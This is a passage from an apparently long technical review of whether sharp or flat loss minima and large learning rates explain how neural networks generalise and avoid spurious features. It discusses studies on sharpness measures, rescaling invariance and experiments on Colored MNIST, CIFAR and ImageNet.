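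Another common argument treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If both parabolas shift sideways by 0.5, the loss at the old minimum rises to 0.125 in the wide one and 2.5 in the sharp one. This argument is less convincing for spurious features. A network that classifies Colored MNIST by colour drops from almost perfect accuracy to chance when the colours are balanced, and there is no reason to expect a small shift in the loss to describe such a change.

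The hypothesis gained new support in 2016, when Keskar and colleagues compared networks trained with small and large batches. Large batches reduced accuracy on new data by up to 5%, even for smaller networks, and the networks with lower accuracy were in sharper minima. According to *Train longer, generalize better* (2017), Keskar and colleagues also found that the accuracy gap remained even when training continued until the loss stopped improving, and that small batches moved the weights farther from their starting point. They suggested that the noise of small batches pushes the weights out of sharp minima.

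But larger batches also mean fewer updates in each pass through the training set. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes later experiments that traced the accuracy gap to the small number of updates and eliminated it by adjusting that number. It also reports training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with batches of up to 8,192 images and no loss of accuracy. This required a larger learning rate for larger batches and a gradual warm-up at the start of training. The large-batch experiments therefore showed that sharpness was correlated with test error, but not that it caused the errors.

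### Rescaling the layers

In 2017, Dinh and co-workers raised the more basic objection that one can change a network's sharpness without changing what it computes. If the input to a ReLU unit grows tenfold, so does its output, so multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves the network's output the same.

Adding a ReLU to the earlier two-weight network gives a network with one hidden neuron, $f(x) = v\cdot\text{relu}(ux)$. For positive weights, the loss is unchanged, and so is the sharpness at a minimum, $u^2 + v^2$.

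| | $u = 1$, $v = 1$ | $u = 10$, $v = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output for input 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Output for input −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharpness | 2 | 100.01 |

The two networks give the same answer to every input, so they generalise equally well, yet one is fifty times as sharp as the other.

Larger networks behave in the same way. Wen, Li and Ma (2023), in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, derive the trace of the Hessian for a two-layer ReLU network that fits its training data exactly under squared error. Without bias terms, it is

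$$\text{Tr}(H) = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(A_i + B_i\big)$$

where $A_i$ is the squared length of input $x_i$ times the sum of squared output weights of the neurons active on it, and $B_i$ is the sum of the squared activations. Multiplying the first layer by 10 and dividing the second by 10 makes $A_i$ a hundred times smaller and $B_i$ a hundred times larger. If both are 4 for every example, the trace rises from 16 to about 800. Rescaling can raise the trace without limit, but it cannot lower it without limit, because the product $A_iB_i$ stays the same.

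This refutes the claim that every sharp minimum generalises badly. It does not settle whether all the flattest minima generalise well, and it does not affect the stability limit, which depends on the actual weights.

### Measures that allow for scale

One reply to the objection is to let large weights move further than small ones when measuring sharpness. Adaptive sharpness does this. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, define its worst-case form as

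$$S^{\rho}_{\max}(w) = \mathbb{E}_{B}\;\max_{|\delta_j|\,\le\,\rho|w_j|}\; L_B(w+\delta) - L_B(w)$$

where $B$ is a random batch of training examples. With $\rho = 0.002$, each weight can move by up to 0.2% of its own size. There is also an average-case form, which uses random changes instead of the most harmful one.

The limit can also apply to the total relative change instead of to each weight separately. For tiny changes around a minimum, the worst case then depends on the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian after each entry $H_{jk}$ is multiplied by $|w_j||w_k|$. In the network with one hidden neuron, all four entries become $(uv)^2$, so the largest eigenvalue is $2(uv)^2$. This equals 2 in both columns of the table, so the adaptive measure gives identical networks the same value. The same argument covers the rescalings possible in networks with normalisation layers and, at least approximately,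 in Transformers.

Adaptive sharpness still depends on the scale of the network's final scores, called logits. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, multiplying its last layer by a constant above 1 makes the network more confident without changing any answer. The cross-entropy loss and the adaptive sharpness then both fall towards zero. Logit normalisation removes this effect by dividing the logits for each image by their standard deviation, so (2, 0) and (20, 0) both become (2, 0).

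A different approach measures curvature relative to how strongly the network's predictions respond to changes in the weights. The Fisher information matrix $G$ records this response, and Ahmed and colleagues define sharpness as

$$S_R = \text{Tr}\big(G^{-1}H\big)$$

Expressing the same network in different coordinates changes $G$ and $H$ by the same factors at a minimum, and the factors cancel in the product. In theory, this holds for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates, not only rescaling.

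In practice, Ahmed and colleagues estimate only the diagonal of $G$, and they acknowledge that the result is only approximately invariant. The definition also assumes that $G$ has an inverse, which it doesn't for the ReLU network in the table. Increasing $u$ while reducing $v$ in proportion leaves every prediction unchanged, so $G$ is zero in that direction. The estimator adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, which also makes the invariance inexact. Ahmed and colleagues report that their measure tracked generalisation better than ordinary sharpness on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but they used only small networks.

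| Measure | Unaffected by rescaling between layers? | Unaffected by the scale of the logits? |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | no | no |
| Adaptive sharpness | yes | no |
| Adaptive sharpness with logit normalisation | yes | yes |
| Fisher-based sharpness | in theory; approximately in practice | not guaranteed |

In *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) point to local entropy as another alternative. It is based on the volume of good solutions around a point rather than on the curvature at that point.

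### How well sharpness predicts test error

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts generalisation in several hundred networks. They compared only networks with the same architecture and training set. They measured the relationship between sharpness and test error with Kendall's rank correlation $\tau$, which is 1 if the sharper of two networks always has the higher error and −1 if it always has the lower. A $\tau$ of 0.30 means the sharper network has the higher error in 65% of pairs.

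The networks came from five sources:

- 56 vision Transformers trained on ImageNet from scratch, with test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%.
- 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet with varying settings.
- 50 versions of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on MNLI, where the task is to decide how two sentences are logically related.
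- ResNet-18 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.
- Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch.

For each of the last two groups, the researchers trained 200 networks and kept those with a training error of at most 1%. The table gives the correlations for worst-case adaptive sharpness. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are test sets with unusual or difficult images. HANS contains sentence pairs that mislead networks that rely on simple cues, such as shared words.

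| Networks | Test data | $\tau$ with logit normalisation | $\tau$ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers, ImageNet | ImageNet | 0.08 | −0.42 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.07 | −0.41 |
| CLIP, fine-tuned | ImageNet | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| | ImageNet-R | −0.39 | −0.51 |
| | ImageNet-A | −0.41 | −0.58 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | MNLI | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| | HANS, shared words | −0.09 | −0.24 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.30 | −0.36 |
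| | corrupted images | 0.18 | −0.42 |
| Transformers, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | −0.20 | −0.68 |
| | corrupted images | −0.23 | −0.63 |

The flat-minima hypothesis predicts positive correlations throughout, but most are negative or close to zero. Low sharpness was not a reliable sign of a good network either. Average-case sharpness with logit normalisation did correlate positively with error for the Transformers trained from scratch, at 0.42 to 0.46 on ImageNet and 0.29 to 0.43 on four shifted test sets. But for Transformers of the same kind pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the correlation with ImageNet error was between −0.11 and −0.25.

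Sharpness was more consistently related to the learning rate than to generalisation. CIFAR-10 networks trained with larger learning rates had lower adaptive sharpness, especially among networks with the same data augmentation (random changes to the training images). Within these groups, sharpness also correlated strongly with test error for the ResNets, though not for the Transformers. CLIP networks trained with larger learning rates also had lower sharpness, but they had higher error on the shifted test sets.

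Andriushchenko and colleagues explain the CLIP result by noting that CLIP starts with features that already work on many kinds of images, and large steps change these features more. A network trained from scratch has no such features to lose. The learning rate can therefore have the same effect on sharpness in both cases while generalisation improves in one and worsens in the other. This is evidence that width and generalisation can both depend on the learning rate without one causing the other.

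The BERT networks are particularly relevant to spurious features because they differed only in their random seed and so had the same learning rate. They had similar accuracy on MNLI, but their error rates on the HANS pairs with shared words ranged from about 45% to 95%. Flatter networks tended to make more errors on these pairs, the opposite of what we would expect if wide minima favoured core features. All twelve variants of adaptive sharpness that the researchers tried correlated negatively with this error, from −0.09 to −0.58. The result may not carry over to networks trained from scratch, or to the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which the researchers did not test here.

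### Why the best measure depends on the data

Different measures of sharpness favour different kinds of solutions. Andriushchenko and colleagues show this with a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_j = u_jv_j$. With a suitable choice of scaling, average-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, while worst-case adaptive sharpness is proportional to the largest absolute value.

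| Coefficients | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

The average-case measure favours the first solution, which is the better guess if only a few inputs matter. The worst-case measure favours the second, which is better if all inputs matter about equally. Which measure predicts generalisation therefore depends on the true relation between inputs and labels. When the researchers trained 200 such models on a problem where few inputs mattered, even the right measure correlated with test loss at only about 0.8.

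### When the flattest networks memorise

Wen and colleagues asked the narrower question that the rescaling objection leaves open: do the flattest minima always generalise? They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and studied two-layer ReLU networks on a simple task. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, all 1 or −1, and the label is the product of the first two. In the experiments, $d$ was 30 and the training set had 100 examples. The networks trained with a version of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that seeks flat minima. The answer depended on small details of the architecture:

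1. **Without bias terms**, all the flattest networks generalise if the training set is large enough, and SAM found one with perfect test accuracy. The same holds with a simplified form of batch normalisation, although the proof then needs a stricter condition on the training set.
2. **With bias terms in the first layer**, some of the flattest networks generalise perfectly and others only memorise. SAM reached a flatter minimum than gradient descent with weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, but its test accuracy was much worse.
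3. **With a simplified form of layer normalisation**, flattest networks of both kinds exist again, but SAM found one that generalised almost perfectly.

The second case works because a bias lets a neuron respond to a single training example and output zero for all the others. The memorising network has one such neuron for each example and returns zero for every input outside the training set. With 100 training examples, it is wrong on all but 100 of about a billion possible inputs. The network that generalises perfectly needs only four active neurons, which detect the four combinations of the first two numbers. Both networks have the lowest trace possible for any network that fits the data, $4\sqrt{d+1}$, or about 22.3.

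In this example, a network that memorises everything is as flat as one that has learned the rule, which weakens the earlier argument that memorising exceptions takes finely tuned weights and so leads to sharp minima. The third case shows that SAM can generalise for reasons other than low sharpness, since flatness alone would not have ruled out memorising. The results come from small networks on an artificial task, and Wen and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for deep networks without bias terms.

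### Better networks in sharper minima

Mason-Williams and colleagues tested the hypothesis by comparing a plain baseline with networks trained with SAM, weight decay or data augmentation, alone or in combination. They trained ResNet, VGG and vision Transformer networks on three image datasets with ten random seeds. For each seed, all methods used the same initial weights and the same order of training data.

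Two of their three measures were the Fisher–Rao norm, which weighs the gradients by the size of the weights, and relative flatness, which measures curvature in the last layer with an adjustment for scale. Despite its name, a higher relative flatness means a sharper minimum. The results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Fisher–Rao norm | Relative flatness |
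|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100% | 72.0% | 0.032 | 34.6 |
| Weight decay | 100% | 72.1% | 0.065 | 59.8 |
| SAM | 100% | 79.4% | 0.107 | 75.1 |
| Augmentation | 99.0% | 88.6% | 3.94 | 2,903 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 97.7% | 90.8% | 5.57 | 4,971 |

The baseline was the flattest network, but it had the lowest test accuracy and the lowest, or nearly the lowest, accuracy on corrupted images. Weight decay made the minimum sharper without clearly improving accuracy, so higher sharpness alone did not help. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, SAM improved accuracy from 50.3% to 53.7% while slightly lowering the Fisher–Rao norm.

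These results probably overstate how much sharper the better networks were. All the sharpness measures use the cross-entropy loss without logit normalisation, so they fall as a network becomes more confident on its training data. The baseline had fitted that data completely but the networks trained with augmentation had not, which may explain some of the hundredfold difference in the table.

A smaller experiment avoids this difference in training accuracy. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric rings of points, and moved the rings closer together step by step. All the networks classified the training and test points perfectly, but their sharpness rose as the gap narrowed. The researchers conclude that sharpness can reflect how precise the boundary between classes needs to be. If this holds for images, a network that classifies digits by shape could be sharper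 than one that uses colour, because shape calls for a more intricate boundary. But having to memorise exceptions might make the colour network sharper, so it is hard to predict how the two would compare.

ResNet-18 networks trained with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of 128 were flatter than those trained with a lower rate or larger batches. But within each setting, regularised networks were generally sharper than the baseline. Pooling results from different settings can therefore produce a trend that does not hold within any of them.

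### What a claim about width implies

A claim that a minimum is wide should name the measure used. Logit normalisation alone changed the correlation for the CIFAR-10 ResNets from −0.36 to 0.30, so a researcher who chooses the measure after seeing the results could support either conclusion. Plots of the loss surface are weaker evidence still, because they show only two of millions of directions. Mason-Williams and colleagues found that regularised networks often looked flatter in such plots even when they were sharper by the numerical measures. Barsbey and colleagues use plots of this kind as their evidence for wide minima at large learning rates.

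The choice of measure also depends on the question. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is the right measure for deciding whether gradient descent can stay at a minimum. Comparing what two networks have learned requires a measure that stays the same when weights are rescaled without changing the network's function. With cross-entropy loss, the measure should not depend on the scale of the logits either. The networks should also share an architecture and a training set, because changing either changes the loss surface.

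The same sharpness can have different causes at different learning rates. The step size may explain sharpness close to the stability limit, but sharpness far below the limit needs another explanation, such as the task or the network's confidence. A test for a direct link between width and core feature use should therefore keep the learning rate, batch size and training loss fixed. Even then, a correlation would not show which causes the other.

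## How the learning rate changes the use of core features

The evidence that the learning rate affects core feature use is stronger than the evidence that the width of minima does. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on eleven datasets at a range of learning rates. If a dataset had a known spurious feature, they tested the networks on data in which that feature no longer helped. Larger learning rates usually gave better results, and in a few cases the accuracy differed by more than 50 percentage points.

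### The datasets

Eight of the datasets have a known spurious feature.

| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Bias-conflicting training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | parity of a long string of bits | parity of a shorter string | 10% |
| Moon-star | shape (moon or star) | quadrant of the image that contains the shape | 10% |
| Colored MNIST | digit | colour | 2.5% |
| Double MNIST | left digit | right digit, which is brighter | 2.5% |
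| MNIST-CIFAR | object in a CIFAR-10 photograph | MNIST digit joined to it | 10% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object | type of image corruption | 10% |
| CelebA | gender of the person in a photograph | hair colour | as in the original data |
| Waterbirds | type of bird | background | as in the original data |

The parity dataset gives the most control over difficulty. Each input contains two strings of bits, and the label depends on whether the longer string has an odd number of ones. Flipping any bit in that string changes the label, so the network has to use every bit, and a longer string makes the task harder. In training, the parity of the shorter string agrees with the label 90% of the time. In testing it agrees half the time, so a network that used only the shorter string would score 50%.

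MNIST-CIFAR and Corrupted CIFAR-10 have more bias-conflicting examples because recognising the objects is harder to begin with. Fully connected networks still did poorly on these two datasets, so Barsbey and colleagues raised the share of bias-conflicting examples to 25% for those networks.

The other three datasets are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Barsbey and colleagues added no spurious feature to these because they wanted to know whether the learning rate has a similar effect in ordinary image classification.

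### Training and the choice of learning rates

The networks included fully connected networks, a convolutional network similar to VGG, three ResNets of different sizes and a Swin Transformer (a Transformer for images). In most experiments, SGD ran at a constant learning rate, with no penalty on large weights, until the network classified every training example correctly. In those experiments, a low score on unbiased data can't come from stopping before the network had learned its training examples. The results are averages over at least three random seeds.

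The Swin Transformer experiments on CelebA and Waterbirds were closer to common practice. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet and used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay.

Barsbey and colleagues increased the learning rate until at least one seed diverged or lost more than 25% in test accuracy, and left out the rates beyond that point. This is reasonable for studying learning rates that someone might use, but it means that their plots cannot show any collapse at higher rates.

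### How much accuracy changes

The table gives the lowest and highest values over all the learning rates tried. Accuracy is on unbiased test data, except for CelebA, where it is worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and network | Learning rates | Accuracy (%) | CSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 55.3–85.7 | 0.03–0.15 |
| Moon-star, fully connected | 0.01–0.75 | 74.3–81.2 | 0.26–0.34 |
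| Colored MNIST, ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 68.3–91.5 | 0.38–0.63 |
| Double MNIST, ResNet50 | 0.001–0.1 | 42.0–95.7 | 0.15–0.39 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, ResNet18 | 0.001–0.25 | 26.2–47.5 | 0.23–0.37 |
| MNIST-CIFAR, fully connected | 0.001–0.01 | 35.2–35.4 | 0.11–0.14 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10, ResNet18 | 0.001–0.5 | 35.2–47.8 | 0.27–0.39 |
| CelebA, Swin Transformer | 0.0000001–0.0001 | 40.9–48.2 | 0.12–0.31 |

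These are ranges, so the lowest accuracy in a row may not come from the smallest learning rate, and the network with the highest accuracy may not have the highest CSI. In the plots, though, accuracy and CSI generally rise with the learning rate.

Almost nothing changed for the fully connected network on MNIST-CIFAR, possibly because the learning rates covered only a factor of ten. But even over a 500-fold range, fully connected networks improved only slightly, from 72.7% to 76.1% on Colored MNIST and from 69.3% to 72.5% on Double MNIST.

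Barsbey and colleagues conclude that the learning rate matters more in more expressive networks. On Colored MNIST, the gap between scores at the best and worst learning rates was about 3 points for the fully connected network, 23 for ResNet18 and 31 for ResNet50. The MNIST-CIFAR results fit this conclusion less well. The gap was 21 points for ResNet18 but only 11 for ResNet50 and 9 for the larger Wide ResNet, although the larger networks had a narrower range of learning rates. The architecture can also matter more than the learning rate. On Colored MNIST, the convolutional network scored at least 88.2% at every learning rate, while ResNet50 never scored above 86.4%.

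Unbiased accuracy can also rise without the network relying more on core features. On MNIST-CIFAR, a network might score higher because it ignores the digit, or because it has become better at recognising objects in general. Colored MNIST gives clearer evidence because its digits are easy to recognise when colour is not linked to them, as Nam and colleagues' results showed.

*The Silent Helper* finds that strengthening what it calls the implicit regularisation of SGD (the side effects of training with higher learning rates and smaller batches) improves worst-group accuracy on various datasets. It reports that better overall generalisation does not fully explain the improvement.

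The CelebA result is more modest. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 7 points over a thousandfold range of learning rates, and the best value was still below 50% on a two-class task. The increase is notable because this network was pretrained, and the fine-tuned CLIP networks that Andriushchenko and colleagues studied had higher error on shifted test sets when their learning rate was larger. The two results are compatible because those test sets contained unusual and difficult images rather than one known spurious feature, but they show that a larger learning rate does not help with every kind of shift.

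### What the selectivity indices measure

Accuracy shows whether the network's answers depend on the spurious feature. The CSI and BSI are meant to show whether its neurons do.

Suppose a neuron in a Colored MNIST network has an activation of 2 on every red image and 0 on all others, where red is the usual colour of sevens. On colour-balanced data, its mean activation is 2 for red and 0 for the other colours, so its BSI is $1 \times (2-0)/(2+0) = 1$. Its mean activation is 0.2 for every digit, so its CSI is 0. On the training images, its CSI would be about 0.97, because 97.5% of sevens are red and hardly any other digits are.

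The CSI can still be misleading on unbiased data. Suppose another neuron detects closed loops, with activation 2 on every 0, 6, 8 and 9 and 0 on the other digits. It ignores colour, but its mean activation on the nine digits other than its preferred one is $3 \times 2/9 \approx 0.67$, so its CSI is only 0.5. A network that recognises digits from combinations of such parts would have a lower CSI than one with a separate neuron for each digit, even if neither used colour.

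Barsbey and colleagues' comparisons with other training settings show that this matters in practice. They trained ResNet18 networks, varying one setting at a time. These settings included L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, and focal loss, which gives more weight to examples the network gets wrong.

| Setting varied | Colored MNIST, accuracy (%) | Colored MNIST, CSI | Double MNIST, accuracy (%) | Double MNIST, CSI |
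|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 72.3–92.2 | 0.44–0.64 | 88.1–96.4 | 0.53–0.63 |
| Batch size | 68.4–90.3 | 0.38–0.59 | 85.4–96.6 | 0.38–0.47 |
| Momentum | 68.4–91.2 | 0.39–0.63 | 85.6–95.7 | 0.47–0.57 |
| L2 regularisation | 71.7–89.7 | 0.43–0.87 | 86.8–97.1 | 0.50–0.90 |
| Focal loss | 68.2–91.8 | 0.38–0.63 | 85.0–95.9 | 0.46–0.58 |

On Double MNIST, every learning rate gave a higher CSI than every batch size, yet the best batch size gave slightly higher accuracy than the best learning rate. On Colored MNIST, L2 regularisation gave a CSI of 0.87, far higher than any learning rate did, but no network in that series exceeded 89.7% accuracy. CSI is therefore weak evidence for comparing core feature use between networks trained by different methods. It is more informative for networks that differ only in learning rate, where accuracy and CSI tend to rise together.

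The table also shows that high unbiased accuracy is possible without a large learning rate. Barsbey and colleagues claim that a large learning rate achieves it consistently while also giving a high CSI and a network that tolerates pruning. They measure tolerance to pruning by removing between 10% and 90% of a network's neurons or filters and recording the share of its unbiased accuracy that remains. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, the average share ranged from 25% to 77% across learning rates. Combining a large learning rate with L2 regularisation gave the highest accuracy on this dataset, 94.3%.

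Some of the settings in the table probably work much like the learning rate. If the gradient stays roughly constant, momentum of 0.99 eventually makes each step a hundred times as long as it would be without momentum. But with classical momentum, going from 0.1 to 0.99 also raises the stability limit on sharpness from $2.2/\eta$ to about $4/\eta$, so training can be stable at sharper minima. If the gain in accuracy came from more momentum, that would be evidence against wide minima as the explanation, although the formula is for full-batch training and the networks here used small batches.

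### Which pixels the network uses

To see which parts of an image a network relies on, Barsbey and colleagues use Integrated Gradients. This method compares the image $x$ with a neutral baseline image $x'$, for instance a black one, and gives pixel $i$ the attribution

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $f$ is the network's score for a class. As $\alpha$ goes from 0 to 1, the image changes gradually from the baseline to the real one, and the integral averages the score's sensitivity to the pixel along the way. Suppose a score equals a pixel's brightness up to 1 and then stays at 1, and the pixel has brightness 4. The slope at the actual image is zero, which would suggest that the pixel doesn't matter. Along the path from black, the slope is 1 for the first quarter and 0 afterwards, so the attribution is $4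 \times 0.25 = 1$, which is the whole of the pixel's effect on the score.

Pixel attribution works best when the core and spurious features are in different places. In Double MNIST, one can add up the attribution on each digit and compare the totals. In Colored MNIST, the same pixels carry both shape and colour, so a map of important pixels doesn't show which of the two the network used. With a black baseline, attribution also depends on brightness, so a pixel that is twice as bright gets twice the attribution at the same sensitivity. This inflates the spurious digit's share in Double MNIST because that digit is brighter, but it should affect networks trained at different learning rates similarly.

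Barsbey and colleagues also checked the CSI on Double MNIST by computing the share of attribution on the core digit for five architectures. This share followed the same pattern across learning rates as the CSI, which supports using the CSI to compare learning rates within one architecture. A second attribution method, DeepLIFT, gave similar maps on CIFAR-10.

### Ordinary image classification

Photographs in CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet have no labels for spurious features, so Barsbey and colleagues used indirect measures. Background attribution is the percentage of total attribution that falls on background pixels, which are identified by a segmentation network called DeepLabV3. They also computed attribution entropy, which measures how widely the attribution is spread over the image, on the assumption that a network that uses backgrounds or textures spreads it more than one that uses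 an object's outline.

Networks trained with larger learning rates were more accurate on the CIFAR datasets and, by these measures, relied less on backgrounds and textures. ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet showed the same trend. Barsbey and colleagues take this as strong evidence that large learning rates help in ordinary classification partly by reducing reliance on hidden spurious correlations.

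Background attribution misses reliance on an object's own colour or texture, and it is wrong wherever the segmentation is wrong. Entropy can be high because an object is large or has a complicated outline. The example images make the contrast look sharper than it typically is, because Barsbey and colleagues picked images that more than 75% of the networks with a high learning rate classified correctly and fewer than 25% of those with a low one did. The tables of value ranges leave out these three datasets and Waterbirds, and the plots scale each quantity to its own range, so the size of the effects is hard to judge.

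It is also questionable whether image backgrounds count as spurious features in the standard datasets. A feature is spurious only if its relation to the label changes between training and test data, and the standard test sets come from the same source as the training sets, so blue backgrounds should predict aeroplanes about as well in both. Relying on backgrounds can still reduce accuracy, because some test images have a misleading background and a network that memorised such exceptions in training will get new ones wrong. But this makes the background an imperfect feature, not a spurious one in the sense that applies to Colored MNIST.

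### Other optimisers and the first 1,000 steps

A constant learning rate with plain SGD is unusual in practice, so Barsbey and colleagues repeated parts of the study with other methods:

- With Adam on Colored MNIST, the results were qualitatively the same.
- With PSGD, an optimiser that rescales its steps, and a schedule that lowers the learning rate towards the end, ResNet50 ranged from 24.2% to 93.1% on Colored MNIST. Its best accuracy with plain SGD was 86.4%.
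- With AdamW, weight decay and a gradually falling learning rate, the main findings also held on CIFAR-100. Here the researchers used a validation set to choose which version of each network to keep.
- Training on Colored MNIST until the loss fell below 0.00001 hardly changed accuracy, at either a low or a high learning rate.

*The Rich and the Simple* (2025) compares Adam and SGD directly and finds that Adam gives better worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. It attributes this to Adam learning richer features and SGD learning simpler ones. Since Adam can stay in minima that would be too sharp for gradient descent at the same learning rate, its advantage may have little to do with the width of the minima. Confirming this would require sharpness measurements on the same networks.

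Barsbey and colleagues tested how long the learning rate needs to stay high. They started training ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a learning rate of 0.1 and lowered it to 0.001 after a varying number of steps. About 1,000 steps at the high rate, which is only two passes through the training set with batches of 100, were enough for almost the full effect. On Colored MNIST, the initial learning rate also had its usual effect when they cut it to a tenth after 1,000 steps.

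Cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the stability limit on sharpness a hundredfold, so the network could move into much sharper regions. Cohen and colleagues saw sharpness rise after a smaller cut in full-batch training. If the same happened here, the network kept its advantage while its minimum became sharper, so the advantage did not depend on a wide final minimum. The early steps might instead have moved the network into a region that stays flat. Measuring the sharpness before the cut and at the end of training would help distinguish these possibilities.

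### When the learning rate is too large

*Where Do Large Learning Rates Lead Us?* (Sadrtdinov, Kodryan and colleagues, 2024) studies how large the initial learning rate should be. It covers the high learning rates that Barsbey and colleagues left out, but it does not test spurious features.

Doubling the weights before a normalisation layer leaves the network's output unchanged and halves the gradient. A step at the same learning rate then changes the direction of the weights only a quarter as much, so the effective learning rate falls as the weights grow, even if the nominal one is constant. In their main experiments, Sadrtdinov and colleagues prevented this by keeping the total size of the weights fixed. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate, then either continued at a small learning rate or averaged the weights from several later points in training.

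The results depended on where the initial learning rate lay relative to the convergence threshold, above which training at a constant rate no longer reaches a minimum:

- Below the threshold, test accuracy rose steadily with the learning rate. Continuing at an even smaller rate afterwards did not help.
- In a narrow band just above it, the loss stopped falling at some level above zero, but the second stage then gave the best networks of all. Their accuracy was about the same whichever small learning rate followed.
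- At higher rates, the final networks became worse, and their quality depended on the second learning rate. Lowering the rate gradually through the narrow band could repair much of the damage.
- At the highest rates, the network did no better than chance during the first stage.

The networks that Barsbey and colleagues trained at a constant rate reached 100% training accuracy, which Sadrtdinov and colleagues use as the sign of convergence in simple settings. Their learning rates therefore seem to fall below the threshold, where both studies find that larger rates are better. The match is not exact because Barsbey and colleagues let the weights grow, so a run could have started above the threshold and dropped below it as its effective learning rate fell. Their results do not show that the steady improvement continues at rates beyond those they tried.

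To examine which features networks learn, Sadrtdinov and colleagues also built a task with 16 features, each of which was enough to classify every example, and tested trained networks on data that contained only one feature at a time. At small learning rates, accuracy was similar for all 16 features, and the networks had learned none of them reliably. In the narrow band just above the threshold, the networks specialised, with much higher accuracy on a few features than on the rest. At still higher rates, they learned all of the features less well.

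The experiments on real images used spatial frequencies in place of features. Low frequencies carry broad patches of colour, and high frequencies carry fine detail. On CIFAR-10, networks trained at small learning rates used all the frequencies to a similar degree, with a slight preference for the background colour and low frequencies. Networks trained in the best band of learning rates relied mainly on the middle frequencies, which earlier research had found important for generalisation and robustness. An ordinary ResNet-18 trained with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation showed a similar pattern and reached about 95% test accuracy.

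The preference for middle frequencies suggests that networks trained at large learning rates can favour more complex features if these are more useful. Sadrtdinov and colleagues note that several earlier studies in artificial settings had found that networks learn complex patterns better at small learning rates, while large ones favour patterns that are easy to fit. If that were generally true, large learning rates should increase reliance on spurious features, which are usually easier to fit.

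Specialising could still hurt performance if the network concentrates on an unreliable feature. In the task with 16 features, all of them were equally good, so the experiment shows that the network concentrates on a few features, but not how it would choose between a reliable feature and an easy one. On Colored MNIST, a network that concentrates on colour would do worse than one that uses colour and shape equally. Sadrtdinov and colleagues caution that spurious features may complicate the relationship between learning rate and generalisation.

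### Support from other studies

There were signs before 2025 that the learning rate affects reliance on spurious features. Barsbey and colleagues cite a study by Idrissi and co-workers, which found that, of the settings it examined, the learning rate was the most likely to affect robustness to spurious features. A new method for reducing reliance on these features may therefore look better than it is if the baseline network was trained with a small learning rate.

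Mirzaie and colleagues provide the clearest later support. They experiment with deep networks on several benchmarks and prove for linear models that SGD systematically reduces dependence on spurious features. *The Silent Helper* makes much the same argument about learning rate and batch size, so it is safer to treat the two as one line of evidence than as separate replications. Barsbey and colleagues' results agree on batch size. For ResNet18 on Colored MNIST, changing only the batch size, between 100 and 3, moved unbiased accuracy between 68.4% and 90.3%.

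Beneventano, Pinto and Poggio (2024) show in *How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect of SGD* that SGD with small batches shrinks to zero the first-layer weights on inputs that do not affect the correct answer, while full-batch gradient descent needs an explicit penalty to do the same. The effect is proportional to $\eta/b$, so a tenfold larger learning rate has the same influence as a tenfold smaller batch. In the datasets that Barsbey and colleagues built, the label depends only on the core feature, so the spurious feature is also irrelevant in this sense once the network has learned the core one. Before then, using the spurious feature is the easiest way to lower the training loss, and the tendency to discard irrelevant inputs does not explain why the network would stop using it.

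## Why large steps weaken reliance on spurious features

Several explanations of why large learning rates reduce reliance on spurious features start with early training, when a network learns the spurious feature first. These explanations don't involve the width of minima.

### The spurious feature comes first

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, analyse a two-layer network trained with squared error. Each input is the sum of a core feature $v_c$, a spurious feature $v_s$ and noise. In the first steps, the network behaves almost like a linear model, and the contributions of the two features to its output grow in proportion to

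$$\text{core: } \;\eta t\,\|v_c\|^2\,\frac{n_c}{n}, \qquad \text{spurious: } \;\eta t\,\|v_s\|^2\,\frac{n_{c,s} - n_{c',s}}{n}$$

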